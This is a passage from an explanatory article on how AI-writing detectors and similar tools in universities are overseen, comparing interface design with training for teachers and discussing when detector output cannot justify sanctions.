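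Even then, the article will cover only some of the tools in the cases above. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that detects prohibited behavior by students during tests, but it is less clear whether that covers a detector that checks homework. The list does not include content moderation, and an ordinary access log like Canvas's is not an AI system.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a particular display or require suppliers to measure how often overseers interpret the output correctly. A supplier could measure this cheaply, for example by showing 50 teachers the same report, asking each what "84%" refers to, and rewriting the label until nearly all of them get it right.

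### When training works better than design

Overseers see a good display every time they use the tool, even if they skipped the training. It also helps them under pressure, whereas the pilots in the simulator could explain the automation afterwards but didn't use that knowledge in time. And a principal can't learn from a course whether tonight's alert has been canceled. Design is therefore better than training for conveying an alert's status or a command's effect.

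Training is more useful for ideas that apply to many tools. A teacher who has learned to turn percentages into counts can do it with any detector, even one that wasn't designed to help her. Such courses can be short. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* describes a one-hour class that teaches medical students to draw a tree of counts, which divides everyone tested into the sick and the healthy, then divides each group into positive and negative results. For *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, researchers randomly assigned medical students in South Korea to watch a 15-minute video about such trees or one about the mathematical formula.

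The researchers in South Korea measured the effect with multiple-choice questions, so even a large improvement in scores would not show that trained teachers accuse fewer innocent students.

Both methods depend on a correct explanation. Australian Catholic University told lecturers on its staff page that Turnitin's score came "with 98 per cent confidence". A course based on that page would have taught the same mistake to everyone who attended, and an incorrect on-screen label would spread it even faster.

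### When the output cannot support the sanction

A clearer interface can't help when a tool's output doesn't contain the fact on which the sanction depends. In 2023, ChatGPT's answer about who wrote an essay was not evidence of cheating, and neither a clearer display nor a training course would have changed that. If the rules let students use a chatbot to improve their English but not to supply ideas, even an accurate detector can't show whether a student broke them.

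A clear display can do harm by making weak evidence look official. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. A committee member who sees a neat timeline of page requests, with a student's name at the top and a button marked "Confirm violation", may assume that someone has established what the requests prove.

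Here the designer should change what the overseer can do with the output. The Canvas log could offer "Ask the student" or "Request more records" and have no button for a finding of guilt. A university's misconduct form could require at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the detector or from rereading the same prose, such as an invented reference or a draft history that contradicts the student's account. Some teachers would enter something meaningless, so a colleague would have to read what they wrote.
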